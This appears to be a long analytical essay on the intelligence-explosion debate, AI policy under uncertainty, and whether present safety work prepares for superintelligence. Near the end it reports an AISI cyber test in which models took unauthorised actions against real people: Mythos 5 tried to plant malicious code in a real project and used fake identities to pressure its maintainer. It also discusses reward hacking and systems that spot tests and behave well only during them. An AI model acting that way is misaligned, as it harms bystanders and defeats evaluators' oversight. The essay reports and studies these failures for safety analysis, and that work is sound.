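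Felten then asked what would happen if designing AI were like chess. A machine's skill as a designer would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so progress would follow the slow column in the table and there would be no explosion. He admitted that nobody could be sure, but he had studied computational complexity, the theory of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources, and he found diminishing returns "very plausible" in machine design. He concluded that the burden of proof was on those who predicted an explosion.

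Several readers objected that an Elo rating is a logarithm, so the same straight line becomes an exponential curve if you undo the logarithm. Felten agreed in the third post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), that the two scales make identical predictions about who wins. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart. Those are reasonable grounds for using Elo to rank chess players, but it is hard to see why they should apply to measuring how good a machine is at designing other machines.

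Part of his argument still holds if chess strength is measured by the odds of winning instead of Elo points. A gain of 50 Elo points raises a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about a third, while Felten put the growth of computing power at 60 percent a year. Even on this more generous scale, chess strength grew more slowly than computing power, and a self-improving machine with the same rate of return would improve faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. The argument still depends on chess being a good model for AI research, which is its weakest assumption.

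Chess also has a ceiling, because no one can play better than perfectly. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, when the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500. His fourth post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, argues that for tasks such as recognizing faces, the value of using AI rises sharply once it makes fewer errors than people do, then flattens out as the remaining errors disappear. Felten saw a single step up and no explosion. One reader replied that a sudden step from below human ability to near perfection, across most kinds of work, might change human life as thoroughly as an explosion would. Felten had allowed that better performance on one task could help with others, and he ended by promising to discuss how AI tasks connect. Such links are important for an intelligence explosion because the task in question is building better AI.

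### Thorstad's case and the replies to it

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made the argument more fully six years later. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines might come close to human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

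Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt. First, good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware from 1971 to 2014, but each unit of research effort became eighteen times less productive, so they had to use far more people and money. Second, progress runs into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Third, hardware has physical limits, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fourth, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

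The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. He cited Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom's book includes a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's examples of rapid improvement plausible, but sees no reason to think such improvement would last long enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

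The most serious objection to Thorstad is that diminishing returns don't necessarily prevent an explosion. Human researchers face harder problems each year, and their numbers grow slowly. If AI does the research, every improvement in its efficiency also provides more researchers, because the same computers can then run more copies. Ord sets out a standard version of this model. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI, and hold the number of chips fixed:

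speed of growth = constant × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers contribute, given that some duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is faster than exponential, even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

Readers raised a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Riley Harris's summary of the paper. One commenter defended Thorstad, pointing out that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for demanding a strong argument for an intelligence explosion, and he had not found such an argument. This describes the paper fairly, but it means the paper gives a reason to doubt an explosion without showing that one is impossible.

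In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer Thorstad and other recent sceptics. They combine philosophical replies with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur. They conclude that the hypothesis "continues to demand serious attention", a much weaker claim than Good's that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

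### How much AI speeds up AI research

Felten and Thorstad had to argue mostly from analogies with chess, chips and population, because AI was doing little AI research when they wrote. Some direct evidence is now available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic suspects this is somewhat too high as well.

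One of the company's tests comes closer to the scenario on page 8. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best Claude model sped it up about threefold on average, and in April 2026 its successor sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and got much further than two human researchers had in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

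This evidence supports the first premise of the intelligence explosion, that AI can help develop better AI. It is much weaker evidence for the second, that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds a third claim, that the process could become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the process to an epidemic, which spreads only if each case causes more than one new case. In his model, faster research can speed up progress without pushing AI past that threshold, and if AI does pass it, growing difficulty can later bring it back below.

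Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate where the threshold is. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much better algorithms become when research effort increases, which they put at about 1;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5.

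Progress accelerates without further growth in staff or computing power if the product is greater than 1. The second quantity therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Staff estimated that AI had multiplied productivity by four by the end of that period. If that is right and AI made no difference at the start, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold increase over the same period. The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster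 programming does not provide.

By this estimate, AI had not reached self-sustaining acceleration, so the doubt in footnote 15 was still reasonable ten years later. But the margin is not large for such a rough calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising. They don't rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon. If it does, they think the acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the full range of cognitive tasks that General AI requires.

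## The claim that policy would be almost the same either way

The National Science and Technology Council's committee thought that policymakers should do almost the same things whether they found the idea of long-term risk from superintelligence alarming or silly. It stated this in one sentence on page 8 and gave no argument for it.

### What the claim covers

The sentence compares two cases: one in which superintelligent machines would escape human control unless somebody prevented it, and one in which they would not. If the best federal policies for both are "almost exactly the same", officials don't need to know which case they are in.

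The word "almost" allows for exceptions, but the committee gave none. The claim is also limited to the "near-to-medium term", and it is unclear how long that is in AI. In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "long term" in AI means anything beyond about five years. By that standard, the committee's claim applied only until around 2021, but if the committee had in mind the same 20 years as the covering letter, it applies until 2036.

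The statements on either side of that sentence are weaker. The committee wrote that long-term concerns should have "little impact" on current policy, which allows for some impact, and that they should not be "the main driver" of AI policy. A reader can easily accept both statements and still reject the claim that policy would be almost the same either way, because a secondary concern can still change decisions. For example, fire is not the main driver of an office's design, but architects who take it seriously add a second staircase.

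The claim is also separate from the forecast that General AI was at least decades away. Suppose General AI had been due in 2020, but the only known way to make it safer was research that was worth funding anyway. The best policies would have been the same whether or not the fears were justified. Now suppose it was due in 2060, but the only reliable protection was a treaty that would take 40 years to negotiate and put into force. The government would have had to start in 2020 if it believed the fears, and would have had no reason to start if it didn't. A distant date supports the committee's claim only if the government can put off the necessary work.

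### The argument in three premises

The committee's reasoning probably went something like this:

1. No useful measure available now depends on the fears being justified. Anything worth doing if they are justified is worth doing anyway.
2. If there are exceptions, the government can take them up later and lose little by waiting.
3. The measures worth taking in either case, such as research, safety engineering and monitoring, are enough for now.

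If no useful measure depends on the fears, the best policies are the same either way. The premise about waiting lets this claim survive a few exceptions. The premise that the shared measures are enough makes the claim reassuring to a worried official. If they were not enough and nothing else was available, the best policies would still be the same, but only because the government was helpless.

### A worked example

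Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, prevents 200 units of harm if the fears are justified, and does nothing if they are not. Let *p* be the probability that they are justified. The expected gain from taking the precaution is:

200*p* − 1

This is positive whenever *p* is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5 percent. An official who was 99 percent sure the fears were baseless should still take the precaution, because the expected saving is 2 and the cost is 1.

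So a low probability can't establish that policy would be almost the same either way. If a precaution like this exists, the best policy is to take it if the fears about superintelligence are justified and skip it if they aren't, whatever the odds. The committee's claim holds only if no such precaution exists or the government loses nothing by waiting.

The best case for the committee is one in which the government can wait until it knows whether the fears are justified, and the precaution still costs 1. The government then does at least as well by waiting as by acting now, even if *p* is high, because it never pays for a precaution it doesn't need.

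Now suppose that delay makes the precaution ten times more expensive. If the government has learned nothing by then, it needs a probability above 5 percent to justify paying 10. A government that thought the chance was 2 percent would no longer act, though the precaution was worth taking at its original cost of 1. If the government has learned whether the fears are justified, it can pay the 10 only when they are, for an expected gain of 190*p*. Acting early is then better only if *p* is above 10 percent. The average respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of a bad long-run outcome well above that, so a government that believed them should have acted early.

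The government may also learn the truth too late for the precaution to work. The table gives the value of *p* above which acting now is better, assuming that a government that has missed its chance spends nothing on the precaution and prevents none of the harm.

| Chance of learning too late | Price still 1 | Price rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 10% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
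| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A one-in-ten chance of being too late is a stronger reason to act early than a tenfold rise in price. The committee's position therefore depends heavily on warning. The executive summary calls for monitoring AI worldwide to get "early warning" of changes that might require new policy. But a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to use such a warning, so a policymaker worried about an explosion in particular had good reason not to be reassured.

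The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes. The probabilities are therefore forecasters' personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is often unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, since a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely.

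It is right to distrust any exact threshold, including 0.5 percent. But that doesn't support the committee's claim that policy would be almost the same either way, because the claim compares two cases and doesn't depend on how probable each one is. It depends on whether there were important precautions warranted in only one of them.

### What a worried government could have done in 2016

Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, began work in 2016 on a paper about how to govern the arrival of superintelligence. The abstract of the early version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, lists states among the actors the paper is meant for. In the final version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), the three assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence could arrive this century. They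 ask which aims would then deserve more weight than usual, whatever a person's politics. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many different starting points.

Foreign aid is one of their examples. It makes little difference today whether a poor country gives away 0.1 percent of its income or nothing. If superintelligence made one country so rich that 0.1 percent could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, it would matter enormously whether that country gave 0.1 percent or nothing. So people who disagree about how generous states should be now could still agree that this future calls for a guaranteed minimum.

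Bostrom and colleagues arrive at twelve aims this way. The left-hand column below groups most of them. The other two columns give a rough assessment of what each would have meant for the US government in 2016.

| Aim | Could the government have acted in 2016? | Worth doing if the fears are unfounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, with benefits that reach people soon | Yes, by funding research | Yes |
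| Techniques for keeping superintelligent AI under control | Yes, by funding research | Partly, where they also help with ordinary systems |
| Decision-makers who understand the technology | Yes, by hiring | Yes |
| Institutions that can decide and adapt quickly | Only slowly | Yes |
| A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk | Yes, as a conditional promise | No, but the promise would cost almost nothing |
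| The ability to halt a catastrophic race or contain a dangerous technology | Only by preparing, through study and diplomacy | Mostly no |
| Protection for digital minds, and limits on how fast they multiply | Only by studying the question | Mostly no |

Most of what the government could have done was worth doing regardless of superintelligence, which is good evidence for the committee's claim. The aims that depend most on superintelligence were also the least ready to put into practice. Halting a catastrophic race might require intensive global surveillance or the suppression of scientific knowledge, and no government would have done either in 2016 based on a hypothesis. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that concrete proposals would need further work.

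Two rows are harder for the committee to explain away. The first is the promise to share the gains. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence would put everyone alive at some risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit too. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. A promise that took effect only after such growth would cost nothing if the growth never happened.

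An agreement to share is also a precaution that would be easier to take early. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most countries would gain from such an agreement, just as most homeowners gain from fire insurance. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has less reason to sign. However, the United States already looked like a probable winner in 2016, and a later president or Congress could have dropped the promise.

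The other is preparation for a dangerous race. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that international forums spend more time on hypothetical coordination problems and that policymakers practise on existing ones, which is close to the committee's own claim about capacity. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now" in AI research. He also wanted to lay the foundations for leading groups to pool their research later, and to be able to withhold science and algorithms. Bostrom was one of the most prominent worried researchers, yet an unworried research funder could mostly have followed his near-term advice. MIRI also opposed broad regulation at the time. Only the preparations for later were distinctive, and they would have required few resources.

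Whether such exceptions fit within the committee's "almost" depends on whether policies are compared by cost or by value. The exceptions would have taken up a tiny part of the federal budget, so the two sets of policies were nearly identical in cost. They might not have been so close in value, since the precaution in the worked example costs 1 and prevents 200.

The committee's claim is also more plausible about which policies to adopt than about how much to spend on them. The committee recommended long-term research in either case, but on page 8 it did not suggest how much to spend. A government that expected machines to escape human control would surely have spent far more on preventing it than one that did not. If one government gave the same programme a hundred times as much money as another, their policies would be very different.

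### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Ball shows that someone can reject the committee's forecast and still agree with much of its policy. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In September 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence had an 80 to 90 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. The covering letter had called even human-level AI "very unlikely" in the 20 years after it was written. Yet Ball opposes most proposals to regulate AI in advance.

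Ball's main reason is that early rules are hard to undo. According to a summary by Wiblin, who hosted the interview, Ball fears that governments will focus on rogue AI when the real problem turns out to be the power of AI companies, or will set up regulators that established industries then use to protect jobs. He also thinks imposing a forecast on millions of people takes more confidence than betting on it privately. "We just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology", he said.

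This is a stronger argument for waiting than the committee gave. If Ball is right, the country may be stuck with an early precaution, which could make its true cost much higher than its initial cost. If that raised the cost in the worked example from 1 to 50, the precaution would be worth taking only if the probability exceeded 25 percent. The argument applies well to licensing laws and new agencies, but much less to research grants or a conditional promise, which a government can easily drop.

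Ball supports what he calls "robust" measures, which would help in many possible futures, such as transparency requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and defences against biological and cyber attacks. He thinks some of the technical fixes that would stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide would also make it harder to use the chatbot to build a bioweapon. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after a new generation of models impressed him.

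That year of waiting did little harm, as far as anyone can tell, but it is only one case. Ball also considers the odds of a model going rogue, the central fear, "quite low", partly because he thinks an AI that wanted power would do better by creating wealth than by fighting. He expects superintelligence soon and favours modest policies, but the committee's claim is about people who favour such policies even though they think the fears are justified.

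### Policies that help in one case and harm in the other

So far the exceptions have been measures that are valuable only if the fears are justified. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more serious problem for the committee, because they think defences against one kind of risk can make the other kind worse. They are about as sceptical of superintelligence as the committee was, and regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, that will spread gradually and stay under human control.

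Their main example is what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or a ban on publicly downloadable models. If superintelligence is coming, it helps to have only a few developers to watch. If AI is normal technology, the same policy concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed to the same flaws, as when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

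| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If the fears about superintelligence are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, reporting of incidents, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Technical expertise in government, early warning systems | Helps | Helps |
| Releasing powerful models openly | Helps, by spreading power and defences | May release something nobody can control |
| Licences that limit who can build powerful AI | Harms, by concentrating power | Helps, by making developers easier to watch |

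Narayanan and Kapoor call policies like those in the top two rows "no regret" measures, and the committee would have been comfortable with them. The bottom two rows contradict the claim that policy would be almost the same either way, because the best choice in one case is a bad choice in the other. A compromise between the two choices doesn't obviously help, since releasing every second powerful model would still put some of them beyond anyone's control.

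For now, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging competition and open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This policy depends on their own view of AI, and changing course would be harder than it sounds because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

They also argue from principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding research restricts nobody, but requiring a licence does, so the licence needs a better justification. Someone who accepts the fears can reply that the girl in Azerbaijan never agreed to the risk, and that leaving developers free to impose it on her also rests on a controversial belief, that the risk is small. The principle therefore can't be applied here without some view about how dangerous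 the technology is.

This conflict had little practical importance in 2016, when there were no general-purpose models worth stealing or restricting. Its importance now is probably the biggest change since the committee wrote the report. A government now has to decide whether to allow the open release of powerful models, and doing nothing means allowing it.

### The call for a prohibition

Some people who accept the fears want a policy that no unworried government would adopt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should lift only if most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supports the project. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists,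 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser when the White House report came out.

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, defends the statement against Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast. He complains that America has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence. He wants AI companies to prove their products safe to independent experts before release, as drug companies must. He points out that before a nuclear power company can start building, it must show by calculation that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

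Tegmark thinks the law would not have to define superintelligence. A company with a very powerful system would have to show that it could control the system and that the system would not teach terrorists to make bioweapons. A company that couldn't show this would not get approval.

In this form, Tegmark's proposal is partly consistent with the committee's view. He wants a general safety standard that he thinks any powerful technology should meet, so the same law would be right whether the danger was superintelligence or bioterrorism. But even if nearly the same policies are right whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified, those policies need not be mild. The committee took them to be research, monitoring and work on existing risks, while Tegmark takes them to include a regulator with the power to keep a product off the market.

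Ball replies that such a regulator would not stay within its purpose. AI systems can do so many things that people would soon ask the regulator to protect jobs as well, and established industries would use it to block useful products. He also thinks researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group, which would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

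Ball would normally rely on the courts to make companies pay for the harm they cause. But when Tegmark asked who would collect the damages if everyone was dead, Ball conceded that this kind of liability does not work for extreme risks. If an AI company helped cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company and leave most victims with nothing. He accepts that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy that goes beyond lawsuits, but he disputes that anyone has given a convincing account of how AI would cause extinction.

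Ball had warned that any legal definition of superintelligence would also ban things people want. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, suggests he had a point. Its official summary defines artificial superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The White House committee's General AI would qualify, even if it were no smarter than an ordinary person. The bill would ban such systems permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

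Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It is still a clear example of a policy whose merits depend almost entirely on whether fears about superintelligence are justified. The bill might prevent a catastrophe if they are, but otherwise it would outlaw some of the most useful machines anyone could build.

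### Whether the two sides still agree

The people who disagree most about superintelligence still agree on a good deal of policy. In July 2025 several of them attended a workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

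They agree that governments should require AI companies to be open about their safety measures, have independent auditors test the models, and build enough expertise to follow the technology. They would not let current AI systems control critical infrastructure without human oversight. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside an AI company, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt one will happen. The essay calls many of these actions sensible "in any possible future world", which is close to what the committee wrote nine years earlier.

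The agreement, however, covers only the period before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for this between 2030 and 2035. They think the problem of giving AI the right goals must be solved by then, because they expect other controls to fail against machines much cleverer than people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep working. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, traces the dispute mainly to self-improvement, which the project expects to carry AI past every limit the sceptics rely on within two to ten years.

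Someone who expects that has to start preparing now. The *AI 2027* team has since published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the first steps are joint control over the supply of new chips and shared knowledge of where all the existing ones are. Locating the existing chips gets harder as more are installed, so it would have been much easier in 2016, although few people then could have said which chips to count.

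Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such controls can last. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argue that nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions would delay them briefly at most, and governments would have to keep tightening the rules. This is a strong objection to controls meant to stop others from gaining an ability that already exists. It is weaker against Plan A, which is meant to stop the most advanced developers from racing ahead, because those developers need enormous numbers of chips to do so.

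Judging by these proposals, the same-policies claim fairly described most of what a government could usefully do in 2016, but it no longer holds. The two sides still agree on some sensible first steps, but they now give opposite advice on open models, licensing and whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, rejects the premise about waiting and tells governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

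Even the shared measures have mostly not been adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in May 2026 that there had been no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both sides wanted all of these. The committee assumed that the shared measures would be enough for the time being, but that could only be true if the government adopted them.

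## Whether work on present risks prepares for larger ones

The National Science and Technology Council's committee wanted the government to be ready for superintelligence without making policy about it. It therefore claimed that the best way to build capacity for long-term risks was to work on present ones while investing in longer-term research. If that is right, it is easier to accept the committee's claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified, because officials who fix present problems are also preparing for later ones.

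The capacity claim as a whole is hard to refute, because if someone objects that work on present risks isn't enough, the committee can reply that the research will cover the rest. So it matters how much research the committee wanted, and what kind.

### What the recommendations asked for

Several recommendations deal with present risks. Under recommendation 16, federal agencies would check the AI they use for important decisions about individuals, and recommendation 22 covers cybersecurity. Recommendation 19, on AI safety engineering, comes closest to addressing the control of powerful systems. But it is directed at AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies, so it assigns nothing to federal agencies, and it includes no funding. In a consultation response that MIRI reprinted, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, had asked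 the government to also fund research in this new discipline.

In Recommendation 13, which covers the research half, "long-term" research means research that takes a long time to pay off, not research on distant dangers. The National Science and Technology Council argued for it on economic grounds, saying that companies underinvest in work that won't earn them money soon and that more research would raise growth. The report quotes Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it.

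The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The committee did not reserve any of this, or any increase, for safety or superintelligence. A grant that brought General AI closer would have satisfied recommendation 13 just as well as one that made it easier to control. The companion federal research plan included some discussion of long-term safety, but none of the 23 recommendations is for research on how to manage superintelligence.

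### The cleaning robot

The drafters took their main technical example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its first author spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper discusses accidents, in which a designer intends one task but the system does something harmful instead. It describes five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

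Negative side effects occur when a robot damages something its goal doesn't cover. If it earns a reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are too many fragile things to list. Penalising every change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything.

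Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If the designer rewards bleach use because good cleaning takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Real systems had already done similar things. A program meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

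Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that takes a lot of time or effort to check. A person could judge a cleaning robot well by inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that every time the robot practises. A quicker check, such as looking for visible dirt, gives the robot an incentive to hide the dirt.

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by trial and error without making disastrous errors. For example, a cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

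Distributional shift means a robot's surroundings differ from those it trained in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap. It might also remain just as confident, so nobody gets a warning.

None of these problems requires superintelligence, and greater intelligence doesn't solve them, so the paper appealed to people with very different worries. According to MIRI's collection of responses, X, the laboratory formerly called Google X, told OSTP that these were the right technical challenges for making safer products. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute listed two of the five, scalable oversight and reward hacking, among its research proposals for long-term concerns. Amodei and colleagues thought talk of superintelligent agents often became needlessly speculative, but they expected their work to help with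 "both short- and long-term" risks.

X and Bostrom could agree on the problems and still need different solutions. A company can stop working on safety once its robot is safe enough to sell, but Bostrom wanted methods that would still work on a machine much cleverer than the people supervising it.

### What might carry over

The report's pages on safety suggest an argument for the capacity claim, though the committee didn't make it. Some methods could carry over from one system to another. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals but should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that one learns might work for the other. Institutions could carry over too. The drafters wanted AI developers to learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants, who know how to verify a design and make the case that it is safe. A government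 that had done this for self-driving cars would already have inspectors with experience when more dangerous systems appeared.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further, writing that losing control of an AI system is "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. If so, engineers need only extend existing safety methods.

Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed in his own response to OSTP. He expected general AI to find clever ways around the limits people set for it. Machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, which is quick and usually harmless, but he thought nobody should finish developing a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted a theory that could predict its behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for testing. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by investigating crashes, but that method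 would fail for superintelligence if nobody could recover from the first serious accident.

Critch did think that one present-day field, computer security, had the right habits. Its teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. So his objection is mainly to relying on machine learning methods, and is compatible with the committee's advice to work on current security.

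### Andrew Moore's advice on testing

At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended making a long list of bad outcomes and designing specialised tests for them. He thought this was the most effective safeguard at the time because nobody could see clearly how AI systems reached their results. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that had done well in general tests but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people as gorillas. A test of how it labelled faces might have caught this.

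Moore's method works only if the dangerous outcome is on the list. Amodei and colleagues thought designers could list the main dangers for a robot helicopter, such as flying too close to the ground, but probably not for an AI running a power grid.

The system also has to behave the same way in the test as it does in use. A captioning program does, because it cannot tell the two apart. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a badly behaved system would exploit, revealing its behaviour. They warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

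A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one system in ten would cause serious harm in use, a test catches 90 percent of those, and safe systems always pass. The chance that a system which passes is harmful is:

0.01 ÷ (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1 percent

Now suppose harmful systems recognise the test four times out of five and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 18 percent of them, and the chance becomes:

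0.082 ÷ (0.90 + 0.082) ≈ 8.4 percent

The tester initially put the chance of harm at 10 percent, so they now learn very little from a pass. They also can't tell which of the two results applies without knowing how often systems recognise the test.

### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since met this problem in practice. In July 2026 it was measuring how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, as was then common in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

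In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the model either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the rules.

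Ordinary security practice limited the damage. General network monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment. This supports the committee's view that work on current security also helps against newer dangers. But UK AISI thought several cases were close calls, because limiting the damage depended on alert people and not on a barrier that would reliably stop a more capable system.

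AISI then studied why the model had behaved this way and summarised the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During the test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They replayed the incident without internet access and inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

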